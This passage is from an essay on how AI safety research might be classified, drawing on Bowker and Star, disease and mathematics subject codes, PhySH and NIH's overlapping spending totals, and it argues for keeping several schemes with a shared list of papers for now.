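Bowker and Star argue more broadly that categories become hard to change once other things depend on them. In 1997, the US government decided to let people choose more than one race on official forms. By a conservative estimate, the change would cost several million dollars, because surveys and records across the government used the categories. The decision was also politically contentious. Some multiracial people had marched for it, while many civil rights groups feared it would hide important differences.

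The best standard does not necessarily win. Bowker and Star give the example of VHS, which many people considered inferior to its rival. A standard can succeed because it arrived at the right time, had better marketing or already had many users. An AI safety scheme could spread in the same way if a large funder put it in an application form and researchers then used its headings to describe their work. People who later surveyed the papers would find those headings and might take them for natural divisions.

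Established fields have developed ways to manage these problems. The classification of diseases has been revised roughly every ten years since the 1890s. The Mathematics Subject Classification, which mathematicians use to label papers, also changes about once a decade. Each paper gets one primary code and can have several secondary ones. Counting papers by primary code avoids double counting, and the secondary codes help people find papers that belong in more than one place. This would suit AI safety well, because the maze study could count once and still appear under several headings.

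In 2016, the American Physical Society introduced Physics Subject Headings (PhySH) to replace an older list of numbered codes. PhySH has separate facets, such as research areas, physical systems and techniques, so its editors can add a new technique without changing the list of research areas.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) publishes its annual spending on several hundred diseases and research topics, and can count one project under more than one of them. A $2 million project on depression in people with diabetes could count towards both conditions. The totals therefore add up to more than the NIH spent on those projects, and the agency warns readers not to treat them as shares of one budget. Each figure still shows how much money went to a single subject, such as research involving diabetes. AI safety funders could publish overlapping totals too, if they also gave the total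 without double counting.

### Shared categories now, or several schemes?

The main reason to agree on shared categories now is that people could compare results. Different schemes group the same papers differently, and the shallow review's yearly revisions make its staff estimates hard to compare over time. Also, if categories become harder to change once they spread, a field that postpones the choice may end up with whichever scheme a large organisation happened to adopt.

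But categories are hard to change, which is also a reason not to fix them too early. Chemists once regarded "phlogisticated air" as a kind of substance, and abandoned the category only after Lavoisier changed their understanding of chemistry. AI safety is young enough that some of its central categories could be abandoned too. Researchers still disagree about what counts as an inner alignment failure, and emergent misalignment became a subject of its own within about two years.

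The case for keeping several schemes seems stronger for now, because their users want different things and the categories are still changing. It is weaker for annual counts, where a funder needs the same definitions each year. The field can get much of the benefit of standardisation by sharing a list of papers instead of categories. If surveys used a common list with a permanent identifier for each paper, each survey could keep its own headings, and anyone could calculate where they agreed. The list's editors would still have to settle what counts as AI safety research, or mark the doubtful papers so that others could exclude them.

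Editors can also make revisions less disruptive by labelling one sample of papers under both the old and new categories. Suppose 20 of 100 papers fall under AI control in the old edition, and 30 of the same 100 do in the new one. If the published share then rises from 20% to 30%, the change of definition could account for the whole increase.
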